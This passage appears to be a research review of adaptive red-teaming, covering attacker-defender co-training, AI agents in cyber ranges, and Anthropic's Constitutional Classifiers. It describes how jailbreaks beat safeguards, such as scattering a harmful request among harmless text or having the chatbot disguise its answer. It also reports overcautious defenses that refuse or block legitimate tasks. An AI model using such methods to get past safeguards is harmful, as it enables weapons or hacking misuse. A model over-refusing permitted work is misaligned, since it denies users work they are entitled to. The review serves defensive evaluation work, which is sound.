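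Retraining can also cause forgetting, where a defense learns to stop new attacks but loses its resistance to old ones, much as the retrained spam filters alternated between two states. CoER includes older opponents to prevent this, but they helped only a little. Before step 7, attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time without older opponents and 26.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues trained each version once, so the two-point difference could be luck.

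They also brought back four saved attackers and gave each two attempts at every case. The share of cases broken rose from 0.25% after one attempt to 4.97% after all eight. Eight attempts as weak as the first would have broken at most 2%, so some of the later attempts were stronger. A single attempt would have missed most of the cases that the four attackers could break. The experiment doesn't show whether the defense had forgotten these attacks or never learned to stop them.

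Attackers seem less prone to forgetting. In *GPT-Red*, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. OpenAI ran this test on tasks where a model must follow its developer's instructions over a user's, and the result may not hold for other kinds of attack.

### When the attacks narrow

An attacker that finds one reliable method has little reason to look for others. The defender then trains against that method, and its score improves while other weaknesses remain. Suppose ten kinds of attack each succeed 40% of the time, and the attacker uses only one of them. If retraining cuts that one to 2%, the measured success rate is 2%, but a new attacker who picks among the ten at random would succeed about 36% of the time.

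Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that their attackers narrowed in this way during co-training, and that two techniques meant to prevent it didn't solve the problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) followed the process more closely. The experiment had three runs of 12 rounds each, with a Qwen model as attacker and a smaller Microsoft model as defender. In every round, the attacker trained twice and the defender once.

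To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. A program turned every attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. If d(u) is the average distance between attacks on the same request after u attacker updates, the share of diversity that remains is

sum of d(u) over all requests / sum of d(0) over the same requests.

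A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as the untrained attacker's. The table also gives the share of requests where the attacker's first attempt beat the original, untrained defender.

| Run | Diversity after 4 rounds | 8 rounds | 12 rounds | Success after 4 rounds | 8 rounds | 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 42% | 92% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 4% | 38% | 58% |
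| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 35% | 58% | 77% |

All three attackers became more successful while losing almost 40% of their diversity. Attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical question made up 14% of successful attacks at the start of training and 63% at the end. In two of the runs, diversity rose at first, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value, so an experiment that stopped after a few rounds could have missed the later decline.

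Longer attacks may account for part of the measured loss. They tended to score as more alike even before training, and the average length roughly doubled in two runs. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller but still present, with final figures between 0.68 and 0.72.

The experiment also can't show that co-training caused the narrowing, because it had no attacker trained against a fixed defender for comparison. In OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, attackers trained against a fixed defender were more likely to settle on a few strategies than attackers in self-play, which suggests a different cause. The narrowing may come from rewarding success alone, since one good method is enough to earn the reward.

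OpenAI's remedy was to train one attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks written for one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to target each model's flaws. Using several defenders takes more resources, but it seems better than running more rounds with the same pair.

### Refusals and lost work

The easiest way for an agent to resist every attack is to do nothing. CoER's scoring discourages this. If S is the share of tasks that the defender finishes safely and A the share in which it obeys the attack, its average score is

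1.2S − 0.8A − 0.2.

An agent that always refuses scores −0.2. The untrained agent, with S = 39.6% and A = 41.3%, scores about −0.06, so refusing everything would have lowered its score. On the longest tasks, however, it finished only 22.3% safely and obeyed 55.6% of attacks, for a score of −0.38, so refusing all of those tasks would have raised its score on them. The trained agent didn't resort to refusing them all, and completed slightly more long tasks than the untrained agent.

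Averages can hide losses for particular users. In a test with no attacks, the untrained and finished CoER agents both completed 80.9% of tasks. But the finished agent completed 11 of 16 banking tasks, down from 15, and 12 of 20 shopping tasks, up from 7. The task counts are small, but a bank would want to investigate the drop before installing the update.

CODEL's results show how much the reward for useful work matters. Without it, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%. Attack success also rose from 4.2% to 11.9%, so the extra caution did not make the agent more secure. In the same study, TSGuard on a Llama model held attack success to 3.4%, but the agent completed no tasks safely under attack.

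*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) updates a defense through a growing collection of rules, without retraining the agent's model. After each successful attack, the system writes a rule that describes the warning signs and the right response. For each new task, it adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, this cut the success rate of X-Teaming, an adaptive jailbreak method, from 50% to 7.8%.

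However, the rules came from the same attack method and benchmark as the test, so the system did not face a held-out attacker. Le and colleagues say it may do less well against attacks unlike those it has already seen.

The rules can also block legitimate work. Le and colleagues gave an agent doing harmless tasks the rules that the system had learned from harmful ones. On one benchmark, needless refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%. When the system kept learning during the harmless tasks, it completed 63.1% of them, compared with 64.7% when the rules were fixed. The judge mistook some legitimate steps for harmful ones, and the system turned those mistakes into rules that blocked similar tasks. A wrong label can therefore affect every later user with a similar request, whereas in an ordinary contest it affects one entry in the results.

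### Does the first round predict later ones?

A first-round success rate is weak evidence of the rate several rounds later unless one also knows which side will improve faster. Yang and colleagues ran CODEL with both sides learning and then with one side fixed. Tava's figures combine the three runs and compare the attackers' first three training sessions with their last three.

| Experiment | Who learns | Success rate at the start | At the end | Change |
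|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODEL | Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% | −26 points |
| CODEL | Defender only | 40.4% | 0% | −40 points |
| CODEL | Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% | +39 points |
| Tava | Both sides | about 4% | about 41% | +37 points |

Two of the CODEL experiments began within about two percentage points of each other and ended 63 points apart. When both sides learned, the defender pulled ahead in CODEL but the attacker did in Tava's runs, so knowing that both will learn isn't enough to predict which will gain. One likely reason for the difference is that Tava's attacker trained twice as often as the defender, which learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round.

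Tava's three attackers ranked in the same order against the original defender after four rounds as after twelve, with run 1 first, run 3 second and run 2 last. Their success rates changed much more, and were 42 to 54 points lower after four rounds than after twelve. The matching order is also weak evidence, because with only three runs, two random orders would match one time in six.

The timing of a test also matters, as it did in the spam-filter game. In one of OpenAI's self-play runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Averaging the rate over several rounds, or reporting the highest rate over the last few updates, would give a fairer picture than a single test.

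Early updates may still have lasting value. Le and colleagues stopped their system from writing new rules after the first 100 harmful requests and let X-Teaming attacks continue. Over the whole test, attacks succeeded on 23.4% of requests without the defense, 13.4% with the fixed rules and 9.4% when the system kept learning. The early rules account for about 70% of the reduction. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of continued learning, because both versions were still learning during the first 100 requests.

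## Computer-security contests and cyber ranges with live defenders

In the red-blue experiments, researchers retrained the defense between rounds, while nobody was attacking it. Some conventional computer-security contests have people or programs defend a system during the attack.

Most capture-the-flag contests are puzzle-style, with teams extracting flags from targets that don't change. In an attack-and-defense contest, every team receives an identical copy of a vulnerable machine. Each team has to repair its own copy and keep it running while breaking into the other teams' copies.

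Published solutions can also distort tests of AI on fixed targets, as they did for GPT-5 on Cybench. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 captured 19 of 27 flags on a practice network. The agent had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the 19 as its own work.

### What a patch costs

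DARPA, the US military's research agency, put a price on patching in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, in August 2016, seven automated systems attacked and defended without human help on an isolated network. For each program in each round, a team's score was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if the program stopped working properly or became too slow. Security was 2 if no opponent broke the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the team broke a larger share of its opponents' copies. The score was the product of the three numbers, so a program that was down earned nothing, however secure it was.

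Installing a patched program took it offline for one round, so a team had to decide whether the repair was worth the lost points. Suppose n rounds remain, and opponents would break the unpatched program in a share p of them. Left alone, the program has an average security score of 2 − p over n rounds. A successful patch raises that to 2, but only for n − 1 rounds, and the patched program may keep only a share a of its availability. If the team's attacks go equally well either way, patching pays when

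2a(n − 1) > (2 − p)n.

For a perfect patch (a = 1), this simplifies to pn > 2, so the team should patch if it expects opponents to break the program in more than two of the remaining rounds. If the patch reduces availability by 10% and 50 rounds remain, the threshold rises to about twelve rounds. If opponents would succeed in a fifth of the rounds or fewer, the same patch is never worth making, however long the contest lasts.

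Teams could also inspect the patched programs their opponents were running. By comparing the old and new versions, a team might discover a flaw it had missed, then copy the repair or attack teams that hadn't fixed it. A team that found a flaw therefore had to weigh the protection of patching it early against the risk of revealing it.

The winning system, ForAllSecure's Mayhem, stopped working properly partway through the final. The scoring helps explain how it could still win, because a working program that nobody broke earned 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points per round, half the maximum, without any new attacks or patches. A contest against a fixed defense counts a flaw as soon as somebody finds it, but in DARPA's contest a flaw lost its owner no points until an opponent used it, so the right time to patch depended on what the opponents knew.

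### Design choices that predicted a break

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef et al., 2016) introduced a contest in which patches serve partly to count flaws. Teams first spend about two weeks writing a program to a published specification, and earn points for correctness and speed. Other teams then read the source code and submit test cases that expose flaws, with security flaws worth four times as much as ordinary bugs. Finally, the builders patch their programs. If one patch fixes several failing test cases, the organizers count those cases as one flaw.

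Grouping attacks by the repair that stops them gives a better count of separate weaknesses than the totals from prompt-injection arenas, which include reworded copies of the same attack. Grouping attacks this way is harder with a language model, because retraining changes the model's responses to many inputs at once and it is hard to tell which flaw an update fixed.

In an extended paper of the same name, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) analyzed three of these contests, held in 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams. Programs written in C or C++ were 11 times as likely to have a reported security flaw as programs in statically typed, safe languages, which rule out many memory errors. C and C++ had looked better before the attacks began because the most efficient programs were written in them, and efficiency earned points.

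Teams chose their own languages, so some of this difference may come from the programmers. But a safe language removes a whole class of flaws, while a patch usually removes only one. A forecast based on a design choice like this should therefore stay accurate longer than one based on how many flaws people happened to find.

Successful builders also typically used established cryptography libraries, while unsuccessful ones often left encryption out or implemented it badly. Larger attacking teams found more bugs, but advanced testing tools gave no significant advantage. Teams that had also built a qualifying program found more security flaws than those that hadn't. Similarly, strong defenders in the image, malware and SaTML contests were often strong attackers.

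The contest ends with the repairs, so nobody attacks the repaired programs. Its results show which designs broke and how many distinct flaws they had, but not how long a repaired program would withstand attack.

### AI agents on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, put AI agents into attack-and-defense contests on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. They ran 23 two-team matches of 15 minutes each. Each team had one agent attacking the opponent's machine and another defending its own, both built on Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrative access, while the attacker started with only the opponent's network address.

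| What counts as success | Teams (of 46) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did almost twice as well as attackers by the simplest comparison, a statistically significant difference. When defenders also had to keep their services running, they fell slightly behind, and the difference was no longer significant. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and broke something that worked.

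Fixing one flaw also does not reliably predict whether an attacker will get in, so the 54.3% patching rate is a poor measure of how many defenders were secure. In the match results, attackers broke into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had not. Patching didn't necessarily make machines more vulnerable, because some attackers may have got in before the patch, and an easily found flaw is easier both to patch and to exploit.

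In 10 of the 11 matches that had a winner, both teams had the same number of attack points. Those matches would have been draws if the contest had scored only break-ins, but uptime also counted, so the team whose services had stayed up more won.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that attack and defense were almost evenly matched, but 46 results are too few to support that. Under the strictest definition of defense, their 95% interval runs from a 3.6-point advantage for defenders to a 29.7-point advantage for attackers. That definition also gives the defender credit when the attacker failed to find anything.

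The 15-minute limit probably helped the defenders. Of the 13 attackers who got in, six captured a flag and only one gained full control of the machine. More time might have let others finish. People also had to redirect the agents at times. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they used. Hack The Box has since closed this type of contest, so nobody can repeat the experiment with newer models.

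### The same networks with and without a defender

A match on one machine leaves out most of what happens in a company's network. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing or testing attacks and defenses, come closer. In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported testing the same attacker on several ranges, first alone and then against an AI defender. Their main result is that the attacker's success rate fell from 41–100% alone to 0–55% against the defender.

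The researchers work for Alias Robotics and for CYBER RANGES, a company that sells such exercises and supplied two of the networks. Both companies would benefit if customers decided that ranges need AI defenders. The attacker in the comparison was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on a customer's own computers.

| Network | Defender | Attacker's result undefended | Defended |
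|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | On one computer | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| 6 computers | Covering all computers | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers | On one computer | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 computers | Covering all computers | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 computers | 6 of 13 |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 computers | 11 of 13 |
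| Two linked organizations | Opus 4.6 | 16 computers | 0 |
| Two linked organizations | alias2-mini | 16 computers | 0 |

The two headline ranges don't cover the same tests. The 41% is the share of flags captured across eight networks, only two of which the researchers also tested with a defender. The 55% is the six computers lost on the company network with a defender, divided by the 11 lost without one. That upper limit leaves out the defenders on a single computer, against which the attacker took 60% to 70% of flags, and the alias2-mini run, in which 11 of 13 computers were lost. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also says that flag capture fell from 100% to 0% on two networks, but it fell from 67% on the larger one.

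The zeros in the flag tests have a simpler explanation than skillful defense. On the larger network, the defenders' firewalls made every server unreachable. Nobody tested whether legitimate users could still connect, and under DARPA's rules a server that nobody can reach scores nothing. The defenders also finished their first round of changes within 3 to 15 minutes, while the attacker took at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag on an undefended network, so they had mostly strengthened the fixed controls before the attack got underway rather than responding to it.

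The company network is a better example of live response. The Opus defender, which had a 30-minute head start, changed the network's passwords and blocked thousands of login attempts. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a record of one of the new passwords. The attacker still took control of the whole Windows domain, the central system that manages accounts and computers, but it needed about 12 hours instead of 4, and the defender saved five computers. The password change had itself given the attacker information, much as a visible patch could in DARPA's contest.

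On the same network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus. But it did not change the domain's passwords, and four hours in, it locked itself out of its own machine. Despite the early detection, the attacker took over as many computers as it had with no defender, though it took about half an hour longer.

For the two linked organizations, the fall from 16 computers to none is the clearest apparent success, but the attacker had much less time in the defended tests. Without a defender, it needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the 16 computers, and it took only three in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. One defended test lasted about seven hours and the other under five. The Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and had blocked it 16 minutes later. A fair comparison would give the attacker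 the same time in both conditions.

The Opus defender's actions may not have been needed to keep the attacker from taking any computers, because the attacker also took none in the alias2-mini run. The defender in that run put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, so the attacker faced little more than the controls already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

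The paper reports only one run for each defended condition on the commercial networks, and no repeats for the flag tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' behavior varies between runs and that single runs aren't enough to assess it. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, so a quieter one would probably have escaped detection for longer.

Defended ranges won't necessarily stay challenging as AI improves, even though attackers and defenders can use the same models. One side can improve faster than the other, as happened in the co-training experiments.

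### Stronger controls without a response team

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run larger tests of attacking models, with many runs per network but no live defender so far. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

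The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks and said it could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) had already listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limits of capture-the-flag tests.

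A fixed range can also become too easy within weeks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that rise could be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

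AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI gave it stronger controls and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not deliberately leave a route for the attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section without being told how.

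AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models in the test succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. These are strong results for the network as it stood, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would win twelve times in a row only about 3% of the time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

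*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Zero Energy's computers ran endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks suspicious activity on each machine. But Zero Energy had no security operations center, the team that watches a company's alerts, and neither people nor AI investigated or responded to the attack. Nobody could cut off a compromised computer, change a stolen password or search for what the attacker had left behind. Although the software could react to individual actions, the defense as a whole did not change during the attack.

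Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse, a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation was off, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. This mistake makes the result less useful as a test of the intended design but not necessarily less realistic, since real networks contain such mistakes too. Unlike most companies' networks, the range had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment.

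Better fixed controls still separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which never got past them, from its two successors, which always did. But the test can't distinguish between the successors because both had perfect scores, and it doesn't measure how they would cope with a defender who responds to their attacks.

### When undefended success carries over

An attacker that can't break into a network when nobody responds will rarely manage it when somebody does. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore good evidence that it would also fail against Zero Energy with a response team, given the same time and tools. Defenders' mistakes can create exceptions, as the exposed password on the company network showed, but an undefended test usually gives a rough upper limit on how well the same attacker would do against live defenders.

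An attack's success against live defenders is harder to predict from its success against a fixed defense. The time the attack takes is probably the most useful clue, because each hour gives the defenders another chance to notice it. Suppose a response team has a 10% chance per hour of catching and stopping an intruder. An attack that needs t hours then succeeds with probability 0.9^t. The 10% rate is invented, but the times in the table come from Zero Energy.

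| Attack | Time | Success undefended | Success with the invented response team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | 5.3 hours | yes | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | 15.4 hours | 12 of 12 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median run | 42.6 hours | 11 of 11 | 1% |

Two models that score perfectly without a defender could thus have very different chances against the same defender. Reporting time to success alongside the success rate would let readers estimate these chances for their own response times.

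GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker who was caught could afford to try again. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts would give a 67% chance of at least one success, for at most about $840. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, though, because a team that has caught one intruder can close the route and watch for the next. This ability to respond is the biggest difference between a live defender and a fixed one, and no test of Zero Energy has measured its effect.

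The calculation also assumes that a model would attack in the same way if alarms mattered. A model that tries to avoid detection might need more time or might fail. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Gains on undefended ranges may therefore overstate gains against an alert defender. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, which suggests that testers differ a lot in what they call "hardened".

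Live defenders don't always respond, either. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its human red team against two organizations at the same time with the same methods. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one security team disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other organization, thousands of false alarms buried the real ones and nobody responded. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) also reports that only one team detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the red team eventually took over the Windows domain at both organizations.

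An undefended range would have been a fair model of the organization that never responded, even though that organization employed defenders and owned monitoring tools. The range would not have reproduced the other organization's early containment, but it would still have predicted the final outcome. Two cases can't show how common either result is, but they suggest that before a company discounts a result from an undefended range because it has a security team, it should test how quickly that team acts and whether the intruder stays out.

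In April 2026, AISI said it planned to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. The most informative next step would be to rerun Zero Energy with a response team and no other changes. AISI could then directly compare success rates and times with and without the team, provided it also checked that the defenders kept the company's services running.

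## The record of deployed AI safeguards

A company that runs an AI service can change its defenses whenever somebody breaks them, but few companies publish enough to show what the changes achieve. The main exception is Anthropic, which has released figures for several versions of one defense, so we can check how well each test's results predicted the next test's.

### From the first bounty to the public challenge

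Constitutional Classifiers are filters around a chatbot that block material likely to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes examples from the list, and the developers translate, reword and disguise them before using them to train the classifiers. In the original design, one classifier read the user's request, and another read the chatbot's answer as it appeared and could cut it off partway.

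*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test, a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. About 183 people actively took part over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

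The prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The researchers also traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. They didn't count it against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

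The redesigned version used smaller models and a longer list of permitted content. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of prewritten jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. No single way of transforming the text got all ten test questions answered, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the new version also stopped universal jailbreaks.

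Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get the new design to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For the first five days, nobody got through all eight. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in normal use.

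The automated test was therefore a poor forecast. The bounty's result is less misleading than it looks, because it could have come from a system as strong as the one in the public challenge. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a 4,720-hour test will find none about 28% of the time (e^(−4,720/3,700)). The tests also differed, since the public challenge covered a narrower subject, had fewer questions and gave attackers quicker feedback. Anthropic's own forecast was more cautious than its test results suggested. It said that some universal jailbreaks might get past the classifiers but would take far more effort to find, and the challenge bore this out.

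### What the later versions bought

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) compared an updated version of this design with three successors. Further testing had shown that the design's main weakness was that it judged the request and the answer separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, or get the chatbot to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request.

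Both tricks left a successful attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still found the difference between the two results worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

The first successor replaced the request classifier and the answer classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. It cost about 50% more to run. The second successor saved money by working in two stages. A classifier that cost a third as much to run as the full one screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the full classifier. Together, the two stages cost about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) as much as running the full classifier on everything, and other improvements reduced the cost further.

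The final version starts with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity. The chatbot has already computed that activity, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This works well because the probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes.

In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got at least six of eight questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and universal if it got all eight answered that way.

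| System | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks | Universal ones | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, updated | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and credible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system costs roughly 1% as much as running the chatbot, down from 23.7%. It also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the updated version of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that improvement came either before the new architecture or from a different way of measuring.

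The gain in security is harder to establish from so few successes. If the final system were no better than the original design, a result at least as good as one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries would occur about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably stronger as a group, but the data can't show that the last one is the strongest.

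Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced half of the questions, gave participants practice material and raised the top prize to $35,000, all of which should have helped attackers. But it paid less for partial successes, so participants may have reported fewer of them.

Neither zero in the table is strong evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. One comes from 1,736 hours of testing on the final system, less than half the effort of the public challenge. At the challenge's rate of discovery, a test that short would find nothing about 63% of the time. The other, for the two-stage system, has already proved a poor predictor. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described what it believes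 is the first fully automated attack to develop universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. These results resemble those from re-attacks on published defenses, where a more capable attacker succeeded after the developers' own tests had found little.

### Hours to a universal jailbreak

The 3,700 hours of attack in the public challenge include time spent by everyone who failed. The four people or teams who found universal jailbreaks for the original design reported spending an average of 27 hours each. The total is more useful for planning a bounty, and the average for estimating how many hours a capable attacker would spend.

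The UK AI Security Institute's red team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report also compares two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the earlier one for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes of expert time, while the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

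This is real progress, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required a new method, so some of the difference came from fixing a known weakness. Progress was also much slower outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, put the attack time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

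Results from 2026 suggest that companies have since extended stronger protection to hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. Six hours would be a large improvement on the earlier 10 minutes if that figure applied to hacking, but Davies's category covered many kinds of request.

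OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* calls the next model's safeguards "our most robust yet." AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the published results. AISI's testers had extensive inside access, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported.

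### How costs can rise while every system still breaks

AISI's perfect record of breaking systems is consistent with the rising time needed to break them, because the record shows only whether a determined expert team can succeed in the time it has. If the team is prepared to spend weeks, a system that takes 10 minutes to break and one that takes seven hours both count as broken.

The longer time can stop less patient attackers. Suppose that 1,000 people as skilled as AISI's experts want forbidden help, and that 900 would give up after one hour, 90 would give up after five hours, and 10 would keep going for weeks. All 1,000 would break the 10-minute system, but only 10 would break the seven-hour one. Most real attackers are less skilled, so the actual reduction in successful attackers could be larger.

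Sharing can undo the protection gained by making a safeguard harder to break. If only 10 of 1,000 attackers have the skill and patience to succeed, and one of them posts the method, the other 990 need neither. The added difficulty therefore applies only to the first success, and it protects the public only if the method stays private until the developer blocks it.

At Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour, seven hours of expert time would cost $875, which a criminal group could easily afford. An attacker can also choose a weaker product. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and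 GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. AISI's success against GPT-5.6 before launch doesn't conflict with this, because FAR.AI showed only that its own attacks failed. OpenAI had also blocked the attacks AISI reported.

AISI argues that safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", a period between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. By this standard, a safeguard can be worthwhile even if everyone expects someone to break it eventually, provided the delay is long enough to prepare and other developers don't release an unprotected model with the same capability.

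### Three weeks with Claude Fable 5

The best-documented repair of a model in public use is that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, with stronger protections against use for hacking than any of its earlier models. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite the protections, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

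Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, though the company doesn't say how many. As with the repaired defenses in Tensor Trust, the 99% figure covers only the attack that prompted the fix.

People also disagreed about whether the original attack was serious. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Kate Moussouris, who explains that Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix it. Willison considers it absurd to call that a jailbreak, since fixing security flaws is one of the most useful things a programming model can do. Anthropic has an obvious interest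 in the same conclusion, but its comparison with weaker models is good evidence for it.

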